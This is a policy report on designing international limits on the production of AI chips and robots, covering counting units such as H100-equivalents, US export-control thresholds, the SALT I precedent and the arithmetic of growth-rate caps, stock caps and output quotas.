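# International limits on the production of AI chips and robots: how they could be designed

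## Why anyone would limit the production of chips and robots

An international limit on the production of AI chips or robots would be an agreement between states about how many their industries may build. No such limit exists. The idea comes from researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and about how fast an economy could grow once AI systems do most of the work. Two groups have developed the idea in the most detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which factories would keep making AI chips, but under international supervision. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and mostly known by its subtitle, Plan A, is a scenario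 in which the United States, China and other states let the number of chips and robots grow only as fast as a negotiated cap allows.

### What chips and robots do for AI

An AI chip is a processor designed or mainly used for training and running large AI models, usually in a datacenter. Training fits a model's internal parameters to data, and running the model means using it after training. Both require computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More chips therefore allow a developer to finish a larger training run in a reasonable time and to run more copies of the finished model at once.

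Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations (FLOP). They put the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years for a run of that size, while a thousand at half speed would need a little over three weeks (own calculation). Frontier AI needs thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, which is why the MIRI team think inspectors could keep track of them.

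Better algorithms make AI more capable, as do more chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today (own calculation). A limit on chips can therefore slow AI progress, but it can't stop it without some restraint on research as well.

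Robots matter because they let AI do physical work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every job people now do remotely could also operate machinery, since some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they lacked the ability to see and decide. Binder also expects robot labour to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Such robots could build power stations, chip plants and more robots, and the new chips would run more AI systems to control the robots.

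### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar named this feedback loop in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They divide the loop into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Factory workers might wear phones or other sensors so that an AI system can watch them, advise them as they work and reorganise the process around them. The note puts the gain at about tenfold, combining roughly a doubling from more productive individuals, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling as people who have lost office jobs move into manual work. This stage needs no new kind of machine and could start quickly, but human bodies limit how far it can go.

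The next stage is autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines take over physical labour, including the labour of making robots. No single robot needs to copy itself, as long as the factories together can produce everything they contain. Growth then no longer depends on the supply of workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. That implies a doubling in two years, which they suppose AI management could shorten by a factor of two to four. The second method, which they trust less, is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A naive calculation gives five months. Including the expense of building new factories quickly raises this to between one and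 two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one.

The last stage is very small-scale manufacturing, or nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble a wide range of structures. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, a rat population doubles in about six weeks and fruit flies double in days. The note infers from this that the fastest robots could double is every few days or weeks. An analogy with animals is weak evidence for a claim about industry, but the case for limiting robots doesn't need it, because yearly doubling would be enough to worry a rival state.

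Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to begin later than an intelligence explosion, the parallel loop in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. This is because the tasks of AI research are less varied than physical work, leave far more recorded data to learn from, and happen entirely on computers. The industrial loop should also run more slowly at first. By their figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. Robots would also take longer to deploy. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach its first million units. This suggests that limiting chips is more urgent and that a cap on robots would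 start to restrict production some years later.

Binder estimates a similar speed from different data. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to compute the fastest rate at which a fully automated version of that economy could expand. In his model, physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An economy that could manufacture its workers would not face that limit. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not.

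These results are less independent than they look, because each assumes that machines can do practically all the work of production. Binder grants that current AI is not close to that. He argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He also expects the first doubling of overall output to take several years, since few of the necessary machines exist yet. Robot output currently doubles about every three years, according to the average across all types in Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

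### What a limit is for

The best-known reason to limit production is to delay superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. The hardest of these is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues add misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, and think governments would want years to deal with those even if alignment were easy. Limiting chips helps with delay because AI systems that do AI research run on chips.

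McCluskey's *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a largely sympathetic critique, suggests that the risk from an intelligence explosion may depend more on how much researchers know about alignment when it starts than on how fast it goes. This is a fair objection to treating every additional chip as a danger, but it does little to weaken the case for delay, which would give researchers time to learn more.

Limits could also soften an economic shock. The robot cap matters more here than the chip cap, because workers and governments would have longer to adjust if robots spread slowly. But a generous cap would not preserve jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in the Plan A scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government supports everyone else with a citizens' dividend. McCluskey expects a large labour shock around 2031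 if nobody regulates, so he thinks a robot cap that begins in 2032 would come a little late. He would rather negotiate it separately from the main agreement.

Rapid growth in production could also upset the balance of power between states. When output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and Binder points out that military power still depends on industrial capacity. Small differences in growth have the same effect more slowly. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, calculates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would pull ahead by a factor of nine within ten years. Neither government could safely hold back alone. This is the main reason for wanting an international limit instead of a national one. It is also a reason to doubt that an international limit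 would last because, as Binder says, a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years.

Finally, a limit on production can help keep a wider AI agreement verifiable. The MIRI team argue that danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, and their work would be wasted if new ones could leave the factory uncounted. The total number of chips also matters in case the agreement fails. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a race resumed after years of chip-building might run on ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the parties had at the start. A large robot workforce could also quickly rebuild chip plants that a rival had destroyed, and McCluskey sees the robot cap partly as a guard against that.

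### Production limits, training limits and export controls

A production limit caps the number of chips and robots made. A training limit caps the computation used to train a single AI model, regardless of who owns the chips or how many there are. An export control restricts who may buy chips or the equipment to make them, and does not necessarily reduce the world's total number of chips.

A country that obeyed a training limit could still own an enormous stock of chips and run as many copies of permitted models as it liked. It could also abandon the agreement and train a dangerous model before others had time to react. Scher and colleagues accept that if states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they chose to let chips remain so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on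 inspection and enforcement to address the added risk.

A production limit doesn't restrict how machines are used, so the owner of a modest stock could devote all of it to one very large training run. For this reason, neither proposal relies on counting machines alone. Export controls, which the United States already applies to sensitive technologies, restrain only the buyer when one country imposes them on another. In MIRI's draft, members would aim their controls chiefly at states outside the agreement, so that no state could escape the rules by refusing to sign.

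### The two main proposals

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, an earlier and much darker scenario. Its six authors, listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. By Alexander's account, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down nearly all the old ones, and move them into datacenters that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies may keep training better models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. They must publish their research methods, though customers' use of AI stays private, and they may not let automated research accelerate into an intelligence explosion. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at roughly the level of top human experts. AI-run industry stays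 inside monitored special economic zones, and a passage of the plan that McCluskey quotes caps robot and compute production at fourfold growth a year. Plan A assumes that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan deliberately leaves room for a great deal of growth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander thinks an agreement that simply held things in place would probably collapse.

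MIRI's draft, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published in November 2025, is much stricter about AI itself. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models is capped at 10^23 FLOP. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would limit new models to a scale that developers had already passed. Research that advances toward superintelligence would also become illegal, because of the algorithmic progress described above. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep building narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Existing chips would stay legal and factories could make more, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, would have to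 be in a monitored facility. States that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and to the means of making them. The draft has no fixed end date and is meant for a halt that might last decades.

Neither proposal is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments.

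## What would be counted as an AI chip and as a robot

An agreement that limits production has to define the unit it counts, and manufacturers will then try to get as much as they can out of each unit. They can design more powerful chips, build robots that do more work, or shift robots' work to machines that fall outside the definition. Existing measures of chip performance deal with much of this problem for chips, but there is no comparable measure for robots.

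### Ways of counting chips

The simplest method is to count units. Inspectors would need no technical data, but chips differ too widely for the total to mean much. Nvidia's B30A, for example, reportedly has half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). This method would count them equally, so a firm with a fixed allowance would make only B300s. It would also count a processor from Cerebras, an American company, as one chip, although it has about 57 times the area of an H100. The Cerebras processor fills most of a silicon wafer, the disc from which factories normally cut dozens of chips.

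Researchers often convert chips into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. An exact definition appears in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The definition uses a score from US export law, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Including bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter, less exact numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score stays about the same.

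The drafters chose speed of calculation because they think it matters more than any other feature of a chip, including its memory. This is reasonable for training, but less so for running a finished model, when a chip often has to wait for data. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, counts in H100-equivalents almost throughout, but switches to memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory, to estimate how many AI research assistants a company could run. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. A cap in H100-equivalents would count an H200 as one H100, although it can serve more copies of a large model. To limit the size of an AI workforce, the unit would have to include bandwidth too.

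All these figures are maximums. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes a chip's rated speed as a theoretical ceiling, and Dean assumes that AI developers achieve 40% of it. A developer who reached 60% would get 50% more computation from the same chips (own calculation), and an inspector at the factory could not detect the difference.

Wafer area is another possible unit. Few plants can process the most advanced wafers, and inspectors could count the wafers as they go in. But each generation of chips gets more computing power out of the same area. Dean estimates that computing power per unit of area has historically grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year.

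Suppose a treaty froze the world's stock at one million AI chips, all H100s, and let owners replace old chips with new ones. Dean projected in April 2025 that Nvidia's Rubin chip would run six times as fast as an H100 on about 2.4 times the silicon. If the treaty counted chips, owners could replace every H100 with a Rubin, and the stock would grow to 6 million H100-equivalents. If it counted silicon area, they could have about 417,000 Rubins, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If it counted H100-equivalents, they could have only about 167,000 Rubins, and total computing power would not change (own calculations).

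A limit on yearly output has the same weakness. Dean estimates that the silicon used for AI chips in 2024 would have made 5.5 million H100-sized chips, and that it provided about 5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency he projects for 2027, the same area would provide about 13 million H100-equivalents (own calculation).

### Which chips existing rules cover

A treaty also has to specify which chips to count, since phones, cars and washing machines contain processors too. The US government has had to draw this line for its export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but much the same processing power. A year later the department dropped the test of connection speed, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor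 And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. It added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the October 2023 thresholds. The main category includes any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A lower category includes some less dense chips, also with a TPP of at least 1,600. An H100 has a density of about 19. If a manufacturer divided its circuits among four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960 and would still be in the main category because of its density. If the manufacturer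 divided them among ten, each would have a TPP of 1,584 and would fall outside both categories (own calculation). The ten chips would be slower and more expensive to connect, but a strict production limit would give manufacturers a reason to try this.

A Commerce Department rule in effect since 19 November 2026 applies to the same classes of chip and extends the controls to remote use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 757 H100s (own calculation). Linked data centres count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set how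 many advanced chips countries could import, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The earlier rule came fairly close to a system of national quotas, though it applied to imports and one government controlled it.

Researchers have proposed other definitions. Dean counts chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a density of at least 4, which is just low enough to include Nvidia's best chip of 2021. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations" and adds hardware that owners could effectively repurpose. It concedes that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and leaves the details to an annex. In practice, it relies on the size of a cluster, with the same threshold of 16 H100s as MIRI's agreement. Chips that could train or run AI count as one cluster if they are located together, work jointly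 or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore need monitoring, but two would not, since 16 H100s do not exceed the threshold. The draft sets the connection speed above that of home internet so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident.

This is a sensible way to decide who must accept inspectors, but it can't work for a production limit, because a chip leaves the factory before anyone knows which cluster it will join. A production limit requires classifying each chip model in advance. The American thresholds are a better starting point for that, if negotiators deal with the gap below 1,600.

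### Consumer graphics chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) for home computers are the hardest chips to classify, because they draw video game images with much the same arithmetic that AI requires. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a TPP of about 5,300. That is a third of an H100's TPP but still above the American threshold. Nvidia later made a slightly slower version for China that fell just below the threshold.

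Price is a poor guide to what a treaty should cover. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander correctly reassures readers that an H100 costs $40,000, so any cheaper device they own doesn't contain one. But a cheaper device may still have a substantial fraction of an H100's computing power.

His stronger argument is that small chips are hard to combine. They lose time exchanging data and have too little memory, so they are much less useful together than their raw speed suggests. When he wrote in 2026, the largest successful training run on scattered machines had reached only about 0.1% of a leading model's scale, and even that run used proper AI chips. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could conceivably use that many devices, but it could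 not keep the effort secret.

The estimate depends on how many devices exist. If AI sets off rapid economic growth and factories make far more consumer electronics, someone could gather the same amount of hardware without attracting much attention. Plan A therefore suggests that governments act if consumer output is on course to roughly double. They could cap the output of ordinary consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, or require a redesign that prevents the chips from training AI. They could also do both, capping the old designs but not the new ones. Alexander calculates that at current rates consumer computing power would not double until the mid-2030s. He expects buyers to pay something like a tax in the meantime but never to need a licence.

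Experience with redesigned chips is not encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its RTX 3060 gaming card less attractive for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum by limiting its speed at that task, but within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on some machines. A restriction built entirely into the silicon would be harder to undo, but engineers would still have to distinguish AI training from the very similar calculations that games need. A cap on chip production looks more dependable, though it would make computers more expensive for people who have nothing to do with AI.

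### Possible definitions of a robot

Robots are harder to define, because two machines may do the same job and have almost no parts in common. CSET, a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, cites a standard definition in its comments on a US investigation of robot and machinery imports. Under that standard, a robot is a powered mechanism that has some autonomy, moves in its surroundings to do a task, and is programmable in at least two axes. The International Federation of Robotics, the main source of industry statistics, does not count drones or self-driving cars as robots. CSET notes that some companies count warehouse robots as industrial robots while others don't, so even today's robot totals are uncertain.

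The table shows our own assessment of how five possible definitions apply to five machines. An automated machine tool is a computer-controlled lathe, mill or similar machine that shapes metal parts.

| Definition | Industrial arm | Self-driving car | Drone | Warehouse vehicle | Automated machine tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid form | No | No | No | No | No |
| General-purpose ability | Partly | No | No | No | No |
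| Payload of 10 kg or more | Many | Yes | Few | Most | Unclear |
| Autonomy | Depends on software | Yes | Some | Yes | Rarely |
| AI chip on board | Rarely | Yes | Some | Some | Rarely |

Humanoid form is the easiest feature to recognise, but a definition based on it would exclude all five machines. Manufacturers could also avoid the limit by putting a humanoid's arms on a wheeled base. CSET estimates that humanoids bring in less than 1% of the robot market's revenue, so a limit on them alone would leave nearly all of today's industry unaffected.

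Even humanoids are difficult to trace through trade records. In March 2026 an unnamed robotics executive told Semafor that humanoids had no import classification code of their own, so the Trump administration could not have placed an immediate tariff on Chinese ones. The international customs codes in force since 2022 have entries for industrial robots but none for humanoids. The next edition takes effect in January 2028, although countries may add more detailed codes of their own before then.

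A definition based on general-purpose ability would be closer to what worries people about an industrial explosion, since a robot that can do any job can staff a new factory. But this ability depends largely on software. An update might let an arm that repeats one weld all day do far more varied work, with no change to its motors. A definition based on autonomy has the same problem. Under either definition, factory inspectors would be counting machines whose abilities might change after they were sold.

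Payload is a physical property that inspectors could test. But a definition of robots with a 10 kg minimum payload would leave out small robots that assemble electronics and include self-driving cars, which do no factory work. Manufacturers could also avoid the limits by designing robots to lift only 9 kg.

CSET's comparison of the main robot types suggests that onboard computing would be a poor test of what counts as a robot, even though a chip agreement would already track the processors. Humanoids carry the most complex computers, while industrial arms are among the robots with the least complex. If a treaty counted only robots with powerful onboard processors, manufacturers would move the processors elsewhere, since an arm that takes its instructions from a datacentre needs hardly any computing power of its own.

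Machine tools are probably the most serious omission, because they make parts for other machines, including robots. A cap that excluded them would leave part of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial loop free to grow. The US government treated robots and computer-controlled machine tools as related when it put them in the same import investigation. People or other machines still have to load and repair machine tools, so a cap on robots would slow the spread of machine tools, but this effect would shrink as designers automated those jobs.

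One alternative is to count motors. CSET lists 20 to 30 or more for a humanoid, six or seven for an industrial arm, and two to four drive motors for a warehouse vehicle. If a humanoid with 25 motors counted as one unit, a typical arm would count as about a quarter and a vehicle as about an eighth. Two arms on a vehicle would count as roughly two-thirds (own calculations). An inspector could check the number of motors by opening the machine, and manufacturers could not escape the count by changing the machine's shape. But the number of motors is only loosely related to how much work a machine does, since a robot with the same joints as the humanoid that moved twice as fast would still count as one unit.

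### The missile freeze of 1972

The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), is a well-known example of a limit with the wrong unit. It froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles (silos in the ground and tubes in submarines) for five years, but it did not limit warheads. The agreement left some room to exchange old launchers on land for new ones at sea.

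By then engineers had learned to fit several warheads to one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began to install Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in 1970 and had 550 of them by 1975. Its 1,054 silos then held about 2,150 warheads (own calculation). Poseidon missiles on American submarines typically carried about ten. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s, and its largest new missiles could also carry ten. Both countries kept broadly to the limit on launchers while greatly increasing the number of targets they could destroy.

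Launchers were an attractive unit because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not see how many warheads a missile held. American leaders were also reluctant to give up a technology in which they led. Negotiators on chips might similarly choose pieces or wafers because both are easier to count than computing power. The result could be worse than in 1972, because chips improve in the ordinary course of business, even if nobody looks for a way round the limit. At Dean's rate of 1.35 times a year, the computing power of each year's chips would still grow about 4.5-fold during a five-year freeze on wafer output (own calculation).

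Arms treaties took almost two decades to count warheads directly. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and capped the total at 6,000 on each side. Assigned numbers could still be misleading. New START, signed in 2010, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although some could carry about twenty. *Introducing Plan A* cites the START treaties as the clearest precedent for a deal on AI. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists limits on each country's GPU stock or flow, modeled on arms reduction, as an option that still needs a detailed scenario.

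### Weights and revision

A chip treaty could follow START I's method and publish a table listing how many H100-equivalents each chip model counts as. An independent laboratory would test each new design before mass production. According to Alexander, US rules of January 2026 already require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm that their chips are no more powerful than reported. To account for memory, the treaty could compare each chip with the H100 in both processing speed and memory bandwidth and count it at the higher ratio. An H200 would then count as 1.4. The table would also need to include small chips if they were dense enough to be useful in large numbers.

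A robot's weight in the count should ideally reflect how much human labour it can replace. That would require standard tests on a range of tasks, and laboratories would have to repeat them whenever new software made a robot more capable. According to CSET, policy work on robotics is immature compared with work on semiconductors, and reliable data on production and adoption is scarce. An early agreement would probably have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of motors, with a separate limit for machine tools.

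Any table of weights would soon be out of date. So would the threshold for monitoring, because better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware that a dangerous AI system needs. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, the head of the new international agency could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the agency's Executive Council approved it. This power would help after a sudden discovery, but a steady gain of 35% a year would not look like an emergency. A production limit would therefore also need reviews on fixed dates, and a rule for what happens when the parties can't agree. The treaty could, for instance, forbid factories from shipping a new model until it had been assigned a weight, which would give manufacturers and their governments a reason to agree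 on one quickly.

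## Growth-rate caps, fixed stock caps and output quotas

Once negotiators have agreed on a unit, they need a rule for how many units each party may own or make. The rule can limit the stock (the number of working machines at a given time) or output (the number made in a year), and it can keep that limit fixed or let it rise. Over five years, the choice of rule can change the permitted stock by a factor of a thousand.

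### The formulas

A growth-rate cap lets the stock rise by no more than a set factor each year. The calculation starts from a baseline, S0, which is the stock on an agreed date. If g is the permitted yearly factor, the ceiling after t years is

S(t) = S0 · g^t

With g = 2 the ceiling doubles every year, and with g = 4 it doubles every six months. A party may stay below it.

A fixed stock cap is a single number, K, that does not rise with time:

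S(t) ≤ K

Factories may keep working under such a cap, but only to replace machines that have worn out or that their owners have scrapped.

An output quota, q, is a fixed limit on how many machines factories may make in a year. It says nothing about the stock, but limits it in the end. If each machine works for L years, then after L years all the machines still running date from the quota period, and the stock settles at

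S = q · L

A quota of 30 machines a year, each lasting five years, leads to a stock of 150.

A ban on new production is a quota of zero, under which the stock shrinks to nothing as machines wear out. A cap on factory capacity limits output as a quota does, but a party that abandoned the cap would have to build new production lines before it could make more. A party that abandoned a quota might already have idle lines that it could switch on within weeks.

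### Five years from a stock of 100

The table applies each rule to a party that starts with 100 machines. This assumes that machines last exactly five years, that the first 100 are evenly spread in age, and that the party always builds as many as the rule allows (own calculations).

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-rate cap, 4x a year | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 | 102,400 |
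| Growth-rate cap, 2x a year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Output quota of 30 a year | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Fixed stock cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban on new production | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

A fixed stock cap leaves the factories open, because the party still needs 20 replacements a year to keep 100 machines running. Inspectors would have to confirm each year that 20 old machines had gone out of use.

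The assumption that ages are evenly spread doesn't fit AI chips. When a stock more than triples every year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, about 70 of every 100 chips are less than a year old. For every 100 chips, a party that froze such a stock would need fewer than one replacement in the first year and about 70 in the fifth (own calculation). Its chip plants would stand almost idle for three years and then face a rush of orders. Negotiators could avoid this by letting owners replace chips early, which does no harm if the treaty counts H100-equivalents rather than the number of chips.

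### Why a fixed stock still gets more powerful

The table leaves out progress in algorithms. Effective compute, E, is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If that gain is a factor of a each year, then

E(t) = S(t) · a^t

If each chip's effective compute triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it will be 243 times higher after five years (3^5). A party held to 100 chips by a fixed stock cap would then have as much effective compute as 24,300 of today's chips. Over the same period, a party's effective compute would grow 7,776-fold under a 2x cap, which lets the stock double every year, and about 249,000-fold under a 4x cap (own calculations).

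Even under a ban on new production, better algorithms would keep raising effective compute for a while. In the example above, effective compute would rise from 100 to 240 after one year and to 1,620 after four, and would collapse only when the last chips failed. To keep it constant, the party would have to scrap two-thirds of its chips every year, which would leave less than half a percent of its original chips after five years (own calculations).

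The threefold gain is uncertain. At the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, algorithms would only double in efficiency every year, and effective compute under a fixed cap would grow by a factor of 32 in five years. A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, though AI systems that did the research might speed it up.

### The same rules applied to today's chips

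Estimates of the world's AI chips differ in what they include. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the tracked capacity of the major technology companies at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 and 21.3 million in the last quarter of 2025, which is growth of about 3.4x a year (own calculation). 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or 3.3x a year. The two growth rates are close, but they may rest on much the same sales data.

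The stock has grown faster than informed people expected. In April 2025 Dean projected that it would grow by 2.25x a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. On that path it would have reached about 18 million at the end of 2025 (own calculation). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew by 2.5x a year. That is also slower than the stock's actual growth, but it describes individual machines and leaves out the growing number of them.

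The next table starts from 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and runs to the end of 2030. It again assumes that chips last five years. The last two columns give effective compute, measured in H100s running 2025 algorithms (own calculations).

| Rule | Stock at end of 2030 | Effective compute, algorithms gain 3x a year | Effective compute, algorithms gain 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
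| No limit, growth stays at 3.3x a year | 8.1 billion | 2.0 trillion | 260 billion |
| Growth-rate cap, 4x a year | 8.1 billion (ceiling 21.8 billion) | 2.0 trillion | 260 billion |
| Growth-rate cap, 2x a year | 680 million | 166 billion | 22 billion |
| Output quota at the 2025 level | 74 million | 18 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Fixed stock cap | 21 million | 5.2 billion | 680 million |

The row without a limit extends a past trend and is hardly a forecast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year and their power needs every 13 months. Together with the growth in performance, the cost trend implies that a dollar buys about 26% more computing power each year. At that rate, a 380-fold increase in the stock would require chip buyers to spend about 120 times as much a year by 2030 (own calculation). They could afford this only if AI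 had already made the economy much larger.

An output quota at the 2025 level would still let the stock of AI chips grow three and a half times in five years. The stock more than tripled in 2025, so that year's output was large, about 15 million H100-equivalents. Five years of output at that level would total 74 million.

A limit on the world's total also leaves the leading developers a lot of room to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the 21.3 million in Cuofano's count. Under a fixed stock cap, the three could expand more than fivefold by buying or renting chips that other firms now use for other work (own calculation). A government that wanted to slow the leading developers would also need to limit their share of the chips,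 or limit training.

### When a growth-rate cap has no effect

A growth-rate cap has no effect if industry would have grown more slowly anyway. The actual stock is the smaller of the ceiling and what firms would build without a treaty. At recent growth rates, a 4x cap on chips would not have restricted production, as the second table shows, while a 2x cap would have started to restrict it within months.

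A 4x cap is even further from restricting robot production today. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers could double their output of established types of robot in 10 to 16 months, or grow it 1.7x to 2.3x a year, based on the most comparable cases of rapid scaling. Output of four-legged robots might double in five to eight months, or grow 2.8x to 5.3x a year, so only the upper part of that range would reach the cap (own calculations). New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, and output can't rise much above its current trend until they open. The cap would matter later if robots began building the factories.

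A party that leaves room under its ceiling can later expand very quickly without breaking the limit. For example, a party that starts with 100 machines under a cap of 4x growth per year, but only doubles its stock each year, would have 800 machines after three years against a ceiling of 6,400. In the fourth year the ceiling would rise to 25,600, and the party could legally multiply its stock by 32 in twelve months (own calculation), shifting the balance before its rivals saw any violation.

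Negotiators could prevent such a sprint by calculating each year's limit from the actual stock of the year before. But then a party that held back one year would permanently lose its unused allowance, so every party would have a reason to build up to its limit even if it didn't need the machines. As a compromise, parties could carry over part of their unused allowance, perhaps for one year.

Governments could also leave production unrestricted until it reaches a trigger level, as Plan A does with consumer chips. They would then avoid administering a limit that restrains nobody, but they would have to negotiate the details in advance, because production might be growing very fast by the time it reached the trigger.

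### Capping the growth of output or of the stock

A treaty that limits growth to 2x a year has to specify whether the limit applies to output or to the stock. A cap on output growth lets factories make up to twice as many machines as the year before, while a cap on stock growth lets the number in existence up to double. In the long run the two rules give the same rate of growth, because a stock built from steadily doubling output also doubles, but in the first years they can differ a great deal.

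Suppose a party's stock of chips grew from 30 to 100 last year, so its output was 70. A 2x cap on the stock would allow it 200 chips after one year, while a 2x cap on output would allow it to make 140 more, bringing the stock to 240. After five years, the stock would be 3,200 under the stock cap and 4,440 under the output cap, ignoring chips that wear out (own calculations).

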